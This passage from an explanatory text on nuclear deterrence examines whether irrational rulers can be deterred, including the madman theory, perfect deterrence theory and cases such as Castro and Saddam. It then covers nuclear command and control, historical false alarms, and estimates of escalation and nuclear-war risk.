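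The consensus rule also makes Article X hard to fix. Since North Korea's exit, several governments have proposed that a state that leaves after breaking the treaty should have to give up the nuclear equipment it acquired as a member, but the conferences have never agreed on such a rule. An amendment would need the approval of a majority of all the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party then on the IAEA Board. Exporters can act without a treaty change, and in 2009 the Security Council encouraged them to write into their contracts a right to take back material and equipment if the buyer leaves or breaks its safeguards agreement. Such a right could deter a state that relies on imported reactors and fuel, but it would do little to deter Iran, which builds its own centrifuges.

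## Which irrational actors can be deterred

If a state builds the bomb in spite of the NPT, its enemies must rely mainly on the threat of retaliation. This threat seems to work only on a rational opponent, and governments have often feared that a new nuclear power would not be one. But people call rulers irrational for several reasons, some of which make deterrence impossible and some of which hardly affect it.

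### What a threat has to overcome

The condition for deterrence is the same as before, with B now standing for the attacker's gain, C for what retaliation would cost him and q for the probability that he himself gives to it:

qC > B.

All three terms depend on the attacker's own values and beliefs. If he values the gain from attacking (B) at 10 and the loss from retaliation (C) at 1,000, deterrence requires him to believe that the chance of retaliation (q) is above 1 per cent. An attacker who is 95 per cent sure that his victim will not retaliate still has good reason to hold back, because his expected loss is 50, five times his gain. The table starts from these values and changes one thing at a time.

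| The attacker | B | C | Belief in retaliation needed to deter him | Would threatening more damage help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has ordinary aims | 10 | 1,000 | above 1% | Rarely necessary |
| Badly wants the prize | 100 | 1,000 | above 10% | Yes, if he believes it |
| Cares little about his country's losses | 10 | 20 | above 50% | Only if it reaches something he values |
| Expects to lose almost everything anyway | 10 | 5 | no belief is enough | No |
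| Is certain that nobody will retaliate | 10 | 1,000 | above 1%, but his q is zero | No |
| Does not weigh consequences | – | – | the condition does not apply | No |

A ruler with strange aims can still be deterred. Cimbala (2017) points out in *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century* that rational deterrence theory deals with the rationality of means, not ends. A ruler who would trade a million lives for a province may pursue that trade logically. To deter him, his enemies need to threaten something he would not trade, such as his own life or his hold on power. In 1980 the Carter administration put more emphasis on targeting the Soviet leadership and its means of control with nuclear weapons, partly because officials thought Soviet leaders valued these most.

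Threatening to remove a ruler deters him only while he thinks he can keep his position by holding back. C is the difference between what he would suffer from retaliation and what he expects to suffer if he holds back. If he would lose 1,000 to retaliation but already expects to lose 995 to a coup or an invading army, C is only 5. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people tend to take bigger risks to escape a sure loss than to make a gain, so a ruler who expects to lose power anyway may gamble even when his expected loss is slightly greater than if he held back.

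Misperception affects q instead. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, discusses four biases that can distort a leader's judgement:

- overconfidence;
- the planning fallacy, which is the habit of underestimating how long a plan will take and what it will cost;
- the illusion of validity, or too much trust in a judgement because the story behind it hangs together;
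- the prominence effect, which leads people to choose by the one consideration that seems most important and neglect the rest.

Chatham House also mentions the tendency to treat very unlikely events as impossible. A ruler who puts the chance of retaliation at 2 per cent should hold back, but he may treat it as zero and go ahead.

Larger threats are a poor remedy for this, because he may well find them less believable, since the victim would have more reason to shrink from carrying them out. If he still believed in a 0.5 per cent chance of retaliation, raising C from 1,000 to 10,000 would be enough to deter him. A clear private warning, or troops stationed where an attack would kill them, would probably do more to raise q. Misperception can also make a ruler easier to deter, if he overestimates his enemy's willingness to fight.

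No signal can deter someone who orders an attack in a rage or under a delusion, without considering the consequences. The only protection is for the people and procedures around that person to stop the order from being given or carried out.

### Why it may help to seem irrational

Unlike the irrational attackers discussed so far, a defender can seem too rational. Its threat to start a nuclear war may not be believed, because it would obviously be among the victims.

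In a 1959 lecture, "The Political Uses of Madness", the strategist Daniel Ellsberg argued that a blackmailer who threatens a very costly war does better if he is "convincingly mad" (McManus 2019, *Revisiting the Madman Theory*). He can seem unpredictable, so that others think him at least 1 per cent likely to do any given thing, or he can seem perfectly consistent but indifferent to the costs of war. With the numbers above, a 1 per cent chance would just fail to deter an attack, and any higher chance would succeed. Thomas Schelling similarly argued that being, or seeming, fully rational and in control does not always help a deterrer. His examples included mental patients and a fanatical anarchist, who could get their way because others believed that they would harm themselves.

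Neither man was advising an American president to act like this. Ellsberg later told McManus that he had meant his theory as a warning about how America's adversaries might behave.

The tactic stems from a puzzle about retaliation. Suppose that a nuclear attack has destroyed a country's main cities. Its surviving leader can kill tens of millions of people in the attacker's country, but this will bring nobody back and may provoke further strikes. The threat to retaliate was meant to prevent an attack that has already happened. If the leader cares only about consequences for his own people, he may have no reason to retaliate. An attacker who knows this will put q at zero.

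*Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* (Kroon, 1996) discusses a philosophical version of the puzzle, in which anyone sincerely ready to retaliate must fail to see that retaliating would be irrational, and must therefore be irrational himself. Bernard Brodie had already drawn the practical conclusion in 1959, that the enemy must expect his victim to be "vindictive and irrational".

The inequality makes the puzzle less severe, because an attacker can be deterred without being sure of a reply. If he thinks there is a one in twenty chance that his victim is vengeful, or that surviving submarine crews will fire whatever their government now prefers, q is 5 per cent and the threat works. Schelling also proposed threats that leave something to chance. In a crisis, a state can act in ways that raise the risk of a war nobody chooses, so it need not claim that it would deliberately choose mutual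 destruction. But this requires a real danger of losing control, so part of the protection against deliberate attack comes from the risk of unintended war.

### Zagare and Kilgour's alternative

The political scientist Frank Zagare argues in *Tri-polar Deterrence* that classical deterrence theory contradicts itself, because it treats players as rational when someone deters them and irrational when they deter someone else.

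He demonstrates this with Chicken, the game that many strategists have used as a model of nuclear rivalry. Two states, A and B, can each cooperate or attack. If both cooperate, each gets its second-best result, worth 3. If one attacks and the other gives way, the attacker gets 4 and the other gets 2. If both attack, each gets 1. When B cooperates, A gets more by attacking than by cooperating, so peace is not an equilibrium. A would hold back if it expected B to attack in reply, but once A has attacked, a rational B would give way and get 2 rather than fight and get 1. To explain peace in this game, a theorist has to assume that A is rational and that A expects B to be irrational.

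In *Rationality and deterrence*, Zagare and Kilgour (2009) also argue that classical deterrence theory has difficulty explaining why the Cold War was stable before the Soviet Union became America's equal. If only a balance of terror prevents war, the United States should have exploited its great advantage in the 1950s.

Their alternative, perfect deterrence theory, requires every player to choose rationally at every point in the game, including points that it may never reach. It also distinguishes between capable and credible threats. A threat is capable if the other side prefers the status quo to the conflict that would follow, and credible if the side making it would rather carry it out than give in. The theory allows both properties to vary, whereas in Chicken every threat is capable and none is credible.

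In the simplest one-sided version, a Challenger decides whether to make a demand, a Defender decides whether to resist or concede, and the Challenger then decides whether to back down or fight. We find the result by working backwards from the last choice.

| Does the Challenger prefer peace to war? | Would it rather fight than back down? | Would the Defender rather fight than concede? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
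| No | Yes | Yes | War |
| Yes | No | No | Peace |
| Yes | Yes | No | The Defender concedes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Peace |

Zagare's *Perfect Deterrence Theory* draws some surprising conclusions from such games. A credible threat does not deter a Challenger that prefers war to the status quo, as in the top row. A credible threat is also not always necessary. In the second row, the Defender would not fight, but the Challenger would back down if the Defender resisted. The Defender can therefore resist safely, and the Challenger makes no demand because it foresees a humiliation.

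A rational player in this theory is one that acts consistently on its preferences, however odd they are. A ruler who prefers a ruinous war to the status quo is therefore a rational Challenger whom nobody can deter. More elaborate versions, in which the players do not know each other's preferences, allow for mistakes about the other side, but none covers a ruler who does not weigh consequences at all.

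In the theory, a Defender who would retaliate after losing everything is rational because he prefers revenge to restraint, which removes the contradiction. We still need to know whether real leaders have that preference, and it is difficult to find out before an attack. This uncertainty can itself deter an attacker, who only needs to think it moderately likely that he faces such a Defender.

### Feigned and reputed madness

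Richard Nixon tried the tactic. He reportedly told his aide H. R. Haldeman that he wanted the North Vietnamese to believe "I might do anything to stop the war". In October 1969 he secretly raised the readiness of American nuclear forces and sent armed B-52 bombers over the Arctic. He hoped this would alarm Soviet leaders into pressing North Vietnam to make peace. The war continued for more than three years. According to an article from Tufts University, several first-hand and scholarly accounts agree that Nixon's gambits won no concessions.

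One failure cannot refute the theory, and Nixon may have failed because nobody believed he was mad. McManus cites research by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who found that Nixon, Nikita Khrushchev and North Korea's leaders could not persuade opponents that they were mad enough to carry out nuclear threats. The tactic may also fail even when opponents are convinced. McManus examined this possibility by asking how opponents responded to leaders they considered mad, rightly or wrongly.

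She distinguishes extreme preferences from a tendency to act without weighing consequences. She also distinguishes madness that seems limited to a certain issue or provocation from madness that seems part of the leader's character. Combining the two distinctions gives four types, and she studied one case of each.

| How opponents saw the leader | Her prediction for his threats | Her case |
|---|---|---|
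| Extreme preferences on one issue | Helpful | Hitler over the Sudetenland, 1938 |
| Irrational when provoked | Potentially helpful | Khrushchev in the Berlin crisis |
| Extreme preferences about everything | Harmful | Saddam Hussein against George W. Bush |
| Irrational at any time | Harmful | Muammar Gaddafi against Ronald Reagan |

The reason for the difference is that a threat also contains a promise. Schelling noted that "one more step and I shoot" deters only if the other person believes he will be safe if he stops. We can add this to the inequality. Let s be the chance that the mad leader attacks his opponent even if the opponent does as he is told, and suppose that such an attack would do the same damage, C. The opponent has reason to comply only when

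(q − s)C > B.

With B at 10 and C at 1,000 as before, a sane leader's threat works if q is 2 per cent and s is zero, because the left side is 20. A leader who seems mad may raise q to 30 per cent, but if he also raises s to 29.5 per cent, the left side falls to 5 and his threat fails. The American and Israeli attack on Iran during negotiations in February 2026 may have had this effect, because an Iranian leader who expects another attack whatever he does has less reason to give way.

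In 1938 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, called Hitler "half mad" in a private letter, but after meeting him told the cabinet that Hitler showed no signs of insanity. McManus argues that British leaders gave way over the Sudetenland because they thought, or at least hoped, that Hitler's extreme aims were limited to uniting Germans. The German occupation of Prague in March 1939 made that hope untenable, and within weeks Britain had promised to defend Poland. Hitler became less able to win concessions as his aims came to seem unlimited.

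These cases show how the mechanism might work, but not how often it does. McManus chose leaders she already expected to fit the types, and she accepts that other factors, such as the opponents' resolve, affected the outcomes.

In a statistical study, *Crazy Like a Fox?*, McManus (2020) measured leaders' reputations for madness by how often news reports called them mad or used similar words. She examined 62,384 yearly observations of pairs of leaders to see who started military disputes with whom, and 759 disputes to see whether the target responded with military action. She published corrected results after finding a coding error.

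A leader with a strong reputation for madness was more likely to become the target of a dispute, which is the opposite of what the madman theory predicts. A slight reputation also raised the risk, but by much less. When a leader with a strong reputation started a dispute, his target was more likely to respond with military action. The only benefit was to leaders with a slight reputation whose countries were weak, with less than about 40 per cent of the two states' combined military capabilities. Their targets were less likely to respond with military action. This result comes from the part of the analysis that the correction changed most.

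A reputation for madness might result from conflict rather than cause it, since newspapers are more likely to call a leader crazy when he is quarrelling with his neighbours. McManus used each leader's reputation from the previous year and controlled for recent disputes, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Saddam Hussein also appears in twelve of the twenty observations that most influenced the result on deterrence, though none of them had much influence alone. The disputes studied also include threats and shows of force far less serious than a nuclear crisis. The study is good evidence against cultivating a strong reputation for madness in ordinary diplomacy, but weaker evidence about a single threat to use nuclear weapons.

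The tactic has kept its appeal despite these results. McManus quotes Donald Trump saying in 2016 that "we need unpredictability", and The Bulwark's *‘Madman Theory’ Confronts a Real Madman* reviews a book by Boys, who suggests that Trump may have embraced the theory at the start of his second term.

### Rulers whom nobody dares to correct

A ruler can also behave irrationally because his officials misinform him. Political scientists call a dictatorship personalist when one person dominates its decisions at the expense of formal institutions. Narang and Sagan, in *The Fragile Balance of Terror*, count such rulers among the reasons deterrence is becoming more fragile. Officials who owe their positions to loyalty have little reason to report that a plan is failing or an enemy is likely to fight. The ruler may then put q far too low, although he would have been cautious had he known the facts.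 Few institutions can restrain him either, so his own biases have more influence on state policy.

The same weakness makes it harder for a personalist dictator to get the bomb. Way and Weeks (2012) argue that such rulers are especially likely to seek nuclear weapons, because they have stronger motives and fewer constraints. But a weapons programme needs a competent bureaucracy for many years. McDermott (2023), in *Psychology, Leaders and New Deterrence Dilemmas*, summarises Narang and Sagan's "personalist paradox", that these rulers are more likely to start a programme and less likely to complete it. CISAC's *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons* reaches the same conclusion from the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's work on Iraq and Libya.

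War on the Rocks' *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, also by Braut-Hegghammer, adds that Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait in 1990. If Saddam had expected a major war over Kuwait, he would have done much better to wait a few years before invading.

Sagan (2018) goes further, claiming that personalist dictators who get nuclear weapons are more likely than other leaders to use them. The argument about information makes this plausible, but no dictator has used nuclear weapons. The only leader to order a nuclear attack was Harry Truman, the president of a democracy, when Japan had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Personalist rulers who succeed in building a bomb may also be unusual, because they must have let some experts work competently. Perhaps they listen to those experts on other matters too.

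### Mao, Saddam Hussein, the Kims and Castro

Mao Zedong alarmed both superpowers. He called the atomic bomb a paper tiger, and in 1957 he told communist leaders in Moscow that if half of mankind died in a nuclear war, the other half would survive and the world would become socialist. The Kennedy administration later discussed stopping China's nuclear programme by force. But China did not yet have the bomb, which gave Mao good reason to claim that he was not afraid of it. After its first test in 1964, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and for decades it kept a small arsenal.

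Mao still took risks. In March 1969 Chinese soldiers ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed river island, although the Soviet Union had far more nuclear weapons. Over the following months Moscow hinted that it might attack Chinese nuclear sites. By October China had agreed to border talks, and its leaders had left Beijing because they feared a surprise attack. Mao had probably underestimated the Soviet reaction, but he responded to the threat once it became clear.

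In 2002, when the United States was considering war with Iraq, supporters of the war made two claims about Saddam Hussein, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Deterrence and the Contemporary Situation in the Middle East*. They held that the United States could never deter him sufficiently, and that he would use nuclear weapons to deter the United States while he attacked his neighbours. The second claim assumes that he understood deterrence well.

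Saddam Hussein's earlier conduct does not fully support either picture. In the 1980s Iraq used chemical weapons against Iranian troops and Iraqi Kurds, who could not reply in kind. In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush warned of severe retaliation if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, destroyed Kuwait's oil installations or supported terrorism. Iraq then fired missiles with conventional warheads at Israel and Saudi Arabia and kept its chemical weapons in reserve, but it set fire to hundreds of Kuwaiti oil wells. The warning seems to have deterred chemical attacks but not the burning of the wells, perhaps because Saddam doubted that burning them would bring the worst retaliation. Iraq may have had other reasons for not using chemical weapons, including the speed of the ground war. Saddam's major errors, over Kuwait in 1990 and the American invasion in 2003, seem to have come from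 misjudging what his enemies would do, which fits the argument about personalist rulers well.

The three Kims who have ruled North Korea have also acquired a reputation for madness. Trump publicly called Kim Jong Un a madman in 2017 and met him the next year. The family's record is violent but fairly consistent. Kim Il Sung invaded South Korea in 1950 only after Stalin approved, and he apparently believed the United States would not intervene in time. North Korea has not invaded again since the 1953 armistice. It has made smaller attacks, such as shelling a South Korean island in 2010, which killed four people, but it usually stops well short of anything that would provoke an American invasion. This suggests that the threat of overwhelming retaliation deters the Kims from starting a large war but does much less to prevent small attacks.

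Fidel Castro is the hardest case for optimists about deterrence. On 26 October 1962, when he expected an American invasion of Cuba within days, he wrote to Khrushchev that if the Americans invaded, the Soviet Union should not let them strike first with nuclear weapons. Khrushchev understood this as a proposal for a first strike and replied that Cuba would have been among the first to perish. Many years later, Castro confirmed that he had expected Cuba to be destroyed.

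However, Castro advised an attack only if the Americans invaded, when he expected his revolution to be lost in any case. This is the row of the table where C shrinks to almost nothing, and a larger American threat would not have changed his mind. A promise not to invade could have, and Kennedy gave one as part of the settlement. The Soviet weapons in Cuba belonged to Khrushchev, who had much more to lose and withdrew them.

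### The missing evidence

No state has ever attacked a nuclear-armed state with nuclear weapons, so nobody can compare leaders who attacked with leaders who held back. The absence of attacks is weak evidence on its own, since even a yearly risk of 1 per cent could easily have produced the same record.

A state's restraint does not prove that a threat caused it. Cimbala lists several other reasons why the superpowers never fought, including memories of the Second World War and both sides' ability to get most of what they wanted without another world war. Zagare sees a related bias in research that focuses on crises and the defender's threats, because it neglects challengers who were content with the status quo or would have backed down. For such reasons, Chatham House concludes that the evidence cannot support high confidence that deterrence will always prevent nuclear use.

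The rulers in the record are not a random sample. Most of those whom opponents called mad, including Saddam and Gaddafi, never had nuclear weapons. No ruler with his own nuclear weapons has yet faced a foreign army about to overthrow him, the situation in which Castro was ready to accept his country's destruction.

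## Accidents, unauthorised use and what follows a first detonation

The threat of retaliation cannot prevent a detonation caused by a worn switch, a false radar signal or a submarine captain who believes that war has already begun. Governments have to guard against these dangers through the way they control their own weapons.

### Always and never

Nuclear weapons should always fire when the legitimate leader orders it, and never otherwise. Strategists call this the always/never dilemma, because most measures that help meet one demand make the other harder to meet. If only the president knows a launch code, no rebellious officer can start a war, but an enemy who kills the president may also prevent retaliation. Sharing the code with a hundred commanders makes retaliation nearly certain, but any of them might misuse it.

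Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that giving lower-level commanders the authority to use nuclear weapons does the most harm early in a crisis. Doing so at that stage makes nuclear use more likely even if neither side crosses a line that the other has drawn.

The United States gave military commanders considerable authority to use nuclear weapons in the 1950s, when it had almost no early warning and no efficient way to send orders to its forces. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes how President Eisenhower first let air defence units use nuclear weapons against incoming bombers, and in 1959 let certain commanders respond to a major attack with nuclear weapons if they could not reach him in time. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, warned that a subordinate commander "could start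 the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Standing orders also called for a full nuclear response if the president died or disappeared during an attack, against both the Soviet Union and China, whichever had attacked. President Johnson revised those orders in 1968. Better communications later allowed presidents to withdraw the remaining delegated authority, and the last known formal delegation ended in 1992.

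### Locks, keys and separate storage

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a warhead from arming until someone enters the right code. American submarines had no comparable device for decades, and until 1997 some crews that had lost contact with their commanders could still have launched their missiles. A lock also depends on the people who run it. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that the Air Force had for years set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros to avoid delaying a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

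The two-person rule requires at least two people to act together. An American squadron of 50 missiles has five launch crews of two officers each. Both officers must turn their keys to cast their crew's vote, and two votes launch the missiles. The table shows why requiring two votes is a reasonable compromise. In it, each crew is assumed to have a 30 per cent chance of being dead, cut off or unwilling when a valid order arrives, and a one in a thousand chance of trying to launch without an order.

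| Votes needed | Chance that a valid order succeeds | Chance of a launch without an order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.8% | about 1 in 200 |
| 2 of 5 | 96.9% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 5 of 5 | 16.8% | about 1 in 10¹⁵ |

The real chance of an unordered launch should be lower still, because the crews also need unlocking codes that arrive with the order. But the calculation assumes that crews fail independently. A false order that looked genuine would reach all five crews at once, and the voting rule would not stop it.

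A state can also store its warheads apart from its missiles, as India and Pakistan are thought to have done for most of their weapons in peacetime. A stolen missile then has no warhead, and a false alarm cannot lead to an immediate nuclear launch. But in a crisis the state has to bring the two together. A rival may take this for preparation to attack, or may strike the stores first.

Submarines at sea also let a government wait before it replies to an attack, because an attacker cannot easily find them. Other ways of protecting a force from surprise attack have proved dangerous in peacetime. Wohlstetter warned in 1958 that keeping more armed bombers in the air would increase the hazard of accidents. The United States did so anyway, and bombers crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, each with four hydrogen bombs on board. Conventional explosives in some of the bombs went off and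 scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. The United States ended its routine flights of armed bombers in 1968.

### One person's decision

In almost every nuclear-armed state, a single head of state appears to have the authority to order nuclear use, according to Wellerstein (2020). An American president does not have to consult anyone. He identifies himself with a code on a plastic card, and a command centre can send his order to the crews about a minute later. The locks, keys and codes confirm that the order is genuine but do not test his judgement.

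Robert Kehler, a retired general who commanded American strategic forces, told Knight-Boyle that an unprovoked order was "the most unlikely of the most unlikely scenarios". Without an incoming attack, officers would not be rushed, and they have a duty to refuse an illegal order. However, military lawyers have already reviewed the prepared strike plans, so an order to carry one out could look lawful, and crews train to execute valid orders quickly. In 1974, when Richard Nixon was drinking heavily and close to resignation, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check any unusual order with him first, although he had no clear legal power to do so.

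The record of past presidents is fairly reassuring. A report reposted by The Republic of Agora (2025) found that they were horrified by plans for total nuclear war and sought to avoid nuclear use even when they threatened it. But the next president may not show the same restraint. One reform would require a second official to agree to any first use of nuclear weapons. Retaliation would remain as fast as it is now, so the reform would weaken the "always" requirement only slightly. It would not help if the president believed that an attack was already on its way.

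### Launch on warning

To launch on warning is to fire before the enemy's warheads arrive, so that they find empty silos. For the United States the sequence would run roughly as follows:

1. Satellites detect the heat of the enemy's rocket engines almost at once.
2. Radars on the ground, which work on a different physical principle, can confirm the attack about ten minutes after the launch.
3. Officers assess the warning and bring the president into an emergency conference.
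4. The president has less than ten minutes to decide.
5. Land-based missiles can leave their silos two minutes after they receive the order. Submarines need about fifteen.

Nobody can recall or disarm a missile in flight. The president may also have to decide before the radars have confirmed an attack. To illustrate how much that matters, suppose satellites produce a serious false alarm once every five years, the radars wrongly confirm one false alarm in a hundred, and both always detect a real attack.

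| | Yearly chance of a real attack | Chance that a satellite alarm is real | Chance that an alarm confirmed by radar is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 0.01% | 0.05% | 5% |
| Severe crisis | 1% | 5% | 83% |

In peacetime, even an alarm confirmed by a second signal is probably false. In a crisis, the same two signals would convince most leaders that an attack was under way, but if they launched, about one time in six they would be starting a nuclear war over a fault. Iklé, the analyst who asked what should follow the detection of cheating, objected to acting on such warnings in a 1973 essay because "the insistence on speed leaves insufficient time for double-checking" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Can Nuclear Deterrence Last?*, 2011).

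### Submarine B-59

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships and aircraft were trying to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. It carried one nuclear torpedo and was out of contact with Moscow. Vadim Orlov, who was on board, later recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, shouted, "We're going to blast them now!" According to Orlov, Savitsky then controlled his anger, consulted two other officers, Vasili Arkhipov and Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface. The National Security Archive, a Washington research group that collects declassified documents, published a translation of Orlov's account.

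The National Security Archive calls Orlov's claim that Savitsky ordered his men to assemble the nuclear torpedo controversial. Peace News compared his account with those of two other Soviet officers and concluded that all three agree on the main points: Savitsky ordered the torpedo prepared, then changed his mind. According to an account from the National Security Archive, Arkhipov in 1997 played down his own role and how close Savitsky had come to firing. He instead described a danger on the surface, when an American plane blinded the men on the bridge with searchlights. He said the captain might have dived by instinct, and once the submarine was under water nobody would have asked whether the plane had been shooting at it or around it.

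The dispute is therefore over how serious the order was and who talked Savitsky out of it. Peace News says Savitsky needed the consent of both other officers to fire. If so, B-59 had a version of the two-person rule, but partly by luck, because Arkhipov belonged to the flotilla's staff and not to the submarine's own crew.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1983 and 1995

On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from an exercise had got into the live warning system. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though he was not aboard. Within minutes, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. The best-known story about the incident is probably misdated. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, remembered a phone call at three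 in the morning about 2,200 incoming missiles, but the exercise data appeared in mid-morning Washington time. His memory better fits a false alarm caused by a faulty computer chip in June 1980.

On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Sunlight on high clouds had confused its sensors. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a malfunction. He reasoned that nobody would start a war with only five missiles, and ground radars later detected nothing. In 2006 the Russian mission to the United Nations denied that Petrov could have averted a war, saying that a decision to launch always needed confirmation from several systems. Blair, however, thought that Soviet leaders with only a couple of minutes to decide would have ordered retaliation if their officers had reported an attack. Both could be right,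 since leaders who expect to die before confirmation comes may not wait for it, even if the rules require it.

On 25 January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a rocket off Norway that looked like a missile from an American submarine. It was a scientific rocket for studying the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crews. President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated, which he said was the first time it had been used in earnest. After a few minutes it was clear that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet arms negotiator, thought Western accounts exaggerated the danger, because relations were good at the time and a single missile would have been a strange way to begin a war.

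### Whether the safeguards worked

*Limits of safety*, a summary of Scott Sagan's research on such events, gives three reasons why organisations that manage nuclear weapons cannot be made fully safe. They are so complex that backup devices often create hidden ways for several devices to fail together. They are tightly coupled, so one failure quickly leads to others. And their members' own interests discourage them from learning from accidents.

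One of his cases illustrates the first point. On 25 October 1962 a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm that was connected to other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, so it signalled fighters with nuclear weapons to take off. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his headlights to stop them. An alarm meant to protect the weapons had nearly put them in the air, in the week when pilots were most likely to believe that war had started.

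The rival school studies "high reliability organisations", such as well-run aircraft carriers. Its members do not assume that people are perfectly rational, but they think good design and management can "compensate for well-known human frailties", according to Sagan's own summary, quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019). Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, takes a similar view of nuclear history. He judged that the 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents he examined ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant", because the people in charge were nearly always careful. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, adds that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban crisis.

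The 1979 alarm supports Tertrais, since a routine cross-check showed within minutes that it was false, but the faulty chip seven months later supports Sagan, because fixing one fault had not prevented the next. Other cases depended on an individual's judgement. Chatham House's *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (2016) describes how Gervase Cowell, a British intelligence officer in Moscow, received the agreed signal for an imminent Soviet attack in November 1962. His source, Oleg Penkovsky, was by then under arrest. Cowell rightly decided not to pass the warning on, although the purpose of the arrangement was for him to do so.

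Counting such incidents cannot settle the argument. If safeguards stop 99 per cent of dangerous technical faults, the chance that they stop twelve in a row is 89 per cent. If they stop only 90 per cent, the chance is still 28 per cent. A clean record over Tertrais's twelve incidents is therefore only about three times as likely with the better safeguards. Other incidents presumably remain secret, particularly outside the United States.

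### Nine states over fifty years

We can extend the earlier calculation of repeated risk to all nine nuclear-armed states. If each has an independent chance q of using a nuclear weapon in any year, for whatever reason, the chance of at least one use in n years is

1 − (1 − q)⁹ⁿ.

Over fifty years the exponent is 450. With q at 0.1 per cent the result is about 36 per cent, and with q at 0.01 per cent it is about 4 per cent. The estimate depends almost entirely on whether each state would average one failure in a thousand years or one in ten thousand, and no nuclear arsenal has existed for even a hundred years.

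Published estimates differ about as widely. In 2005 the office of the US senator Richard Lugar asked security experts for the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years, and their average answer was 29 per cent. In 2008 the engineer Martin Hellman put the yearly chance of a nuclear war arising from a crisis like Cuba's at between 0.02 and 0.5 per cent. A study published in 2024 by the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, for the chance that a nuclear catastrophe would kill more than ten million people by 2045. The median expert said about 5 per cent and the median superforecaster 1 per cent. The last two columns of the table convert these answers to a common scale by assuming a constant yearly risk.

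| Estimate | Event | Chance per year | Chance in fifty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lugar's experts | Any nuclear attack, including terrorism | 3.4% | 82% |
| Hellman | Nuclear war growing out of a major crisis | 0.02–0.5% | 1–22% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | More than ten million deaths | 0.24% | 12% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | More than ten million deaths | 0.05% | 2% |

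These estimates cover different events, so some of the variation between them does not reflect disagreement. No attack occurred in the ten years that Lugar's experts considered. That counts against their estimate but hardly refutes it, since they thought an attack was less likely than not.

Independence is doubtful because a single crisis can raise the risk in several nuclear-armed states at once. A war over Kashmir would do so in India and Pakistan, and a new Cuban crisis would do so in the United States and Russia. For a given q, this correlation makes a first detonation less likely but makes it more likely that other states will follow. In the extreme case, where all nine states run their risk in the same years, the chance of at least one use in fifty years would fall from 36 to about 5 per cent.

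The value of q is just as uncertain. It differs between countries and decades, and experience improves estimates of it only slowly. Someone who thinks q is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.01 per cent, and then sees nine states go fifty years without nuclear use, should raise the probability of the lower figure only from 50 to 60 per cent.

### Could one detonation stay one?

A nuclear war might stay limited because both sides would still have a great deal to lose after a first explosion. Thomas Schelling argued that enemies can settle on limits without talking if the limits are simple enough for both to recognise, such as a national border or the line between military targets and cities. A strike that was plainly an accident might be even easier to contain. Washington and Moscow have had a direct line since 1963, and in 1971 they agreed to notify each other at once of any accidental or unauthorised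 incident that could lead to a detonation.

Doubts that a nuclear war could be kept limited rest largely on command and control. The Australian strategist Desmond Ball argued in 1981 that the headquarters, radars and radio links needed to limit the war would be among the first things destroyed. War on the Rocks argues that American safeguards are mainly meant to prevent nuclear use before the president has authorised any. After a first limited strike, it says, forces need more flexibility to fight and survive, and the danger of an unauthorised launch grows just when leaders most need to show restraint.

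How far a war escalates depends on the chance, r, that each strike provokes another. If r is 30 per cent, seven wars in ten stop at the first strike and fewer than one in a hundred reach a fifth. If r is 80 per cent, only two in ten stop at the first, and about four in ten reach a fifth. Ball's argument implies that r rises as the war continues, because leaders lose the means to stop it. Better communications could lower r, and so could a government's confidence that it can safely wait before responding.

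That confidence comes mainly from a second-strike capability. A government with submarines at sea can spend hours finding out whether an explosion was an accident, who caused it and whether more missiles are coming, and still be able to retaliate. This matters even more where several rivals might be responsible. A government whose whole force is in a few known places may think it must fire at once or lose the chance. But a government with secure forces may still choose not to wait. The United States has had such forces for over sixty years and has kept the option of launching on warning throughout.

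A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could be a global disaster even if the fighting stayed within the region. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that a hundred explosions about the size of Hiroshima's would kill 27 million people directly. Smoke from burning cities would then dim the sun, and if countries stopped trading food, about 255 million people would have none two years later. With 250 much larger weapons, 127 million people would die directly and about two billion would be without food. This second scenario probably assumes more explosive power than the two countries have, since many of their roughly 360 combined warheads are small.

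Estimates of the direct deaths are less disputed than those of the famine. A team at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, calculated in 2018 that much less soot would reach the upper atmosphere after a hundred explosions, with little lasting effect on the climate. A committee of the US National Academies found in 2025 that it was still very uncertain how much would burn, how high the smoke would rise and how harvests would respond.

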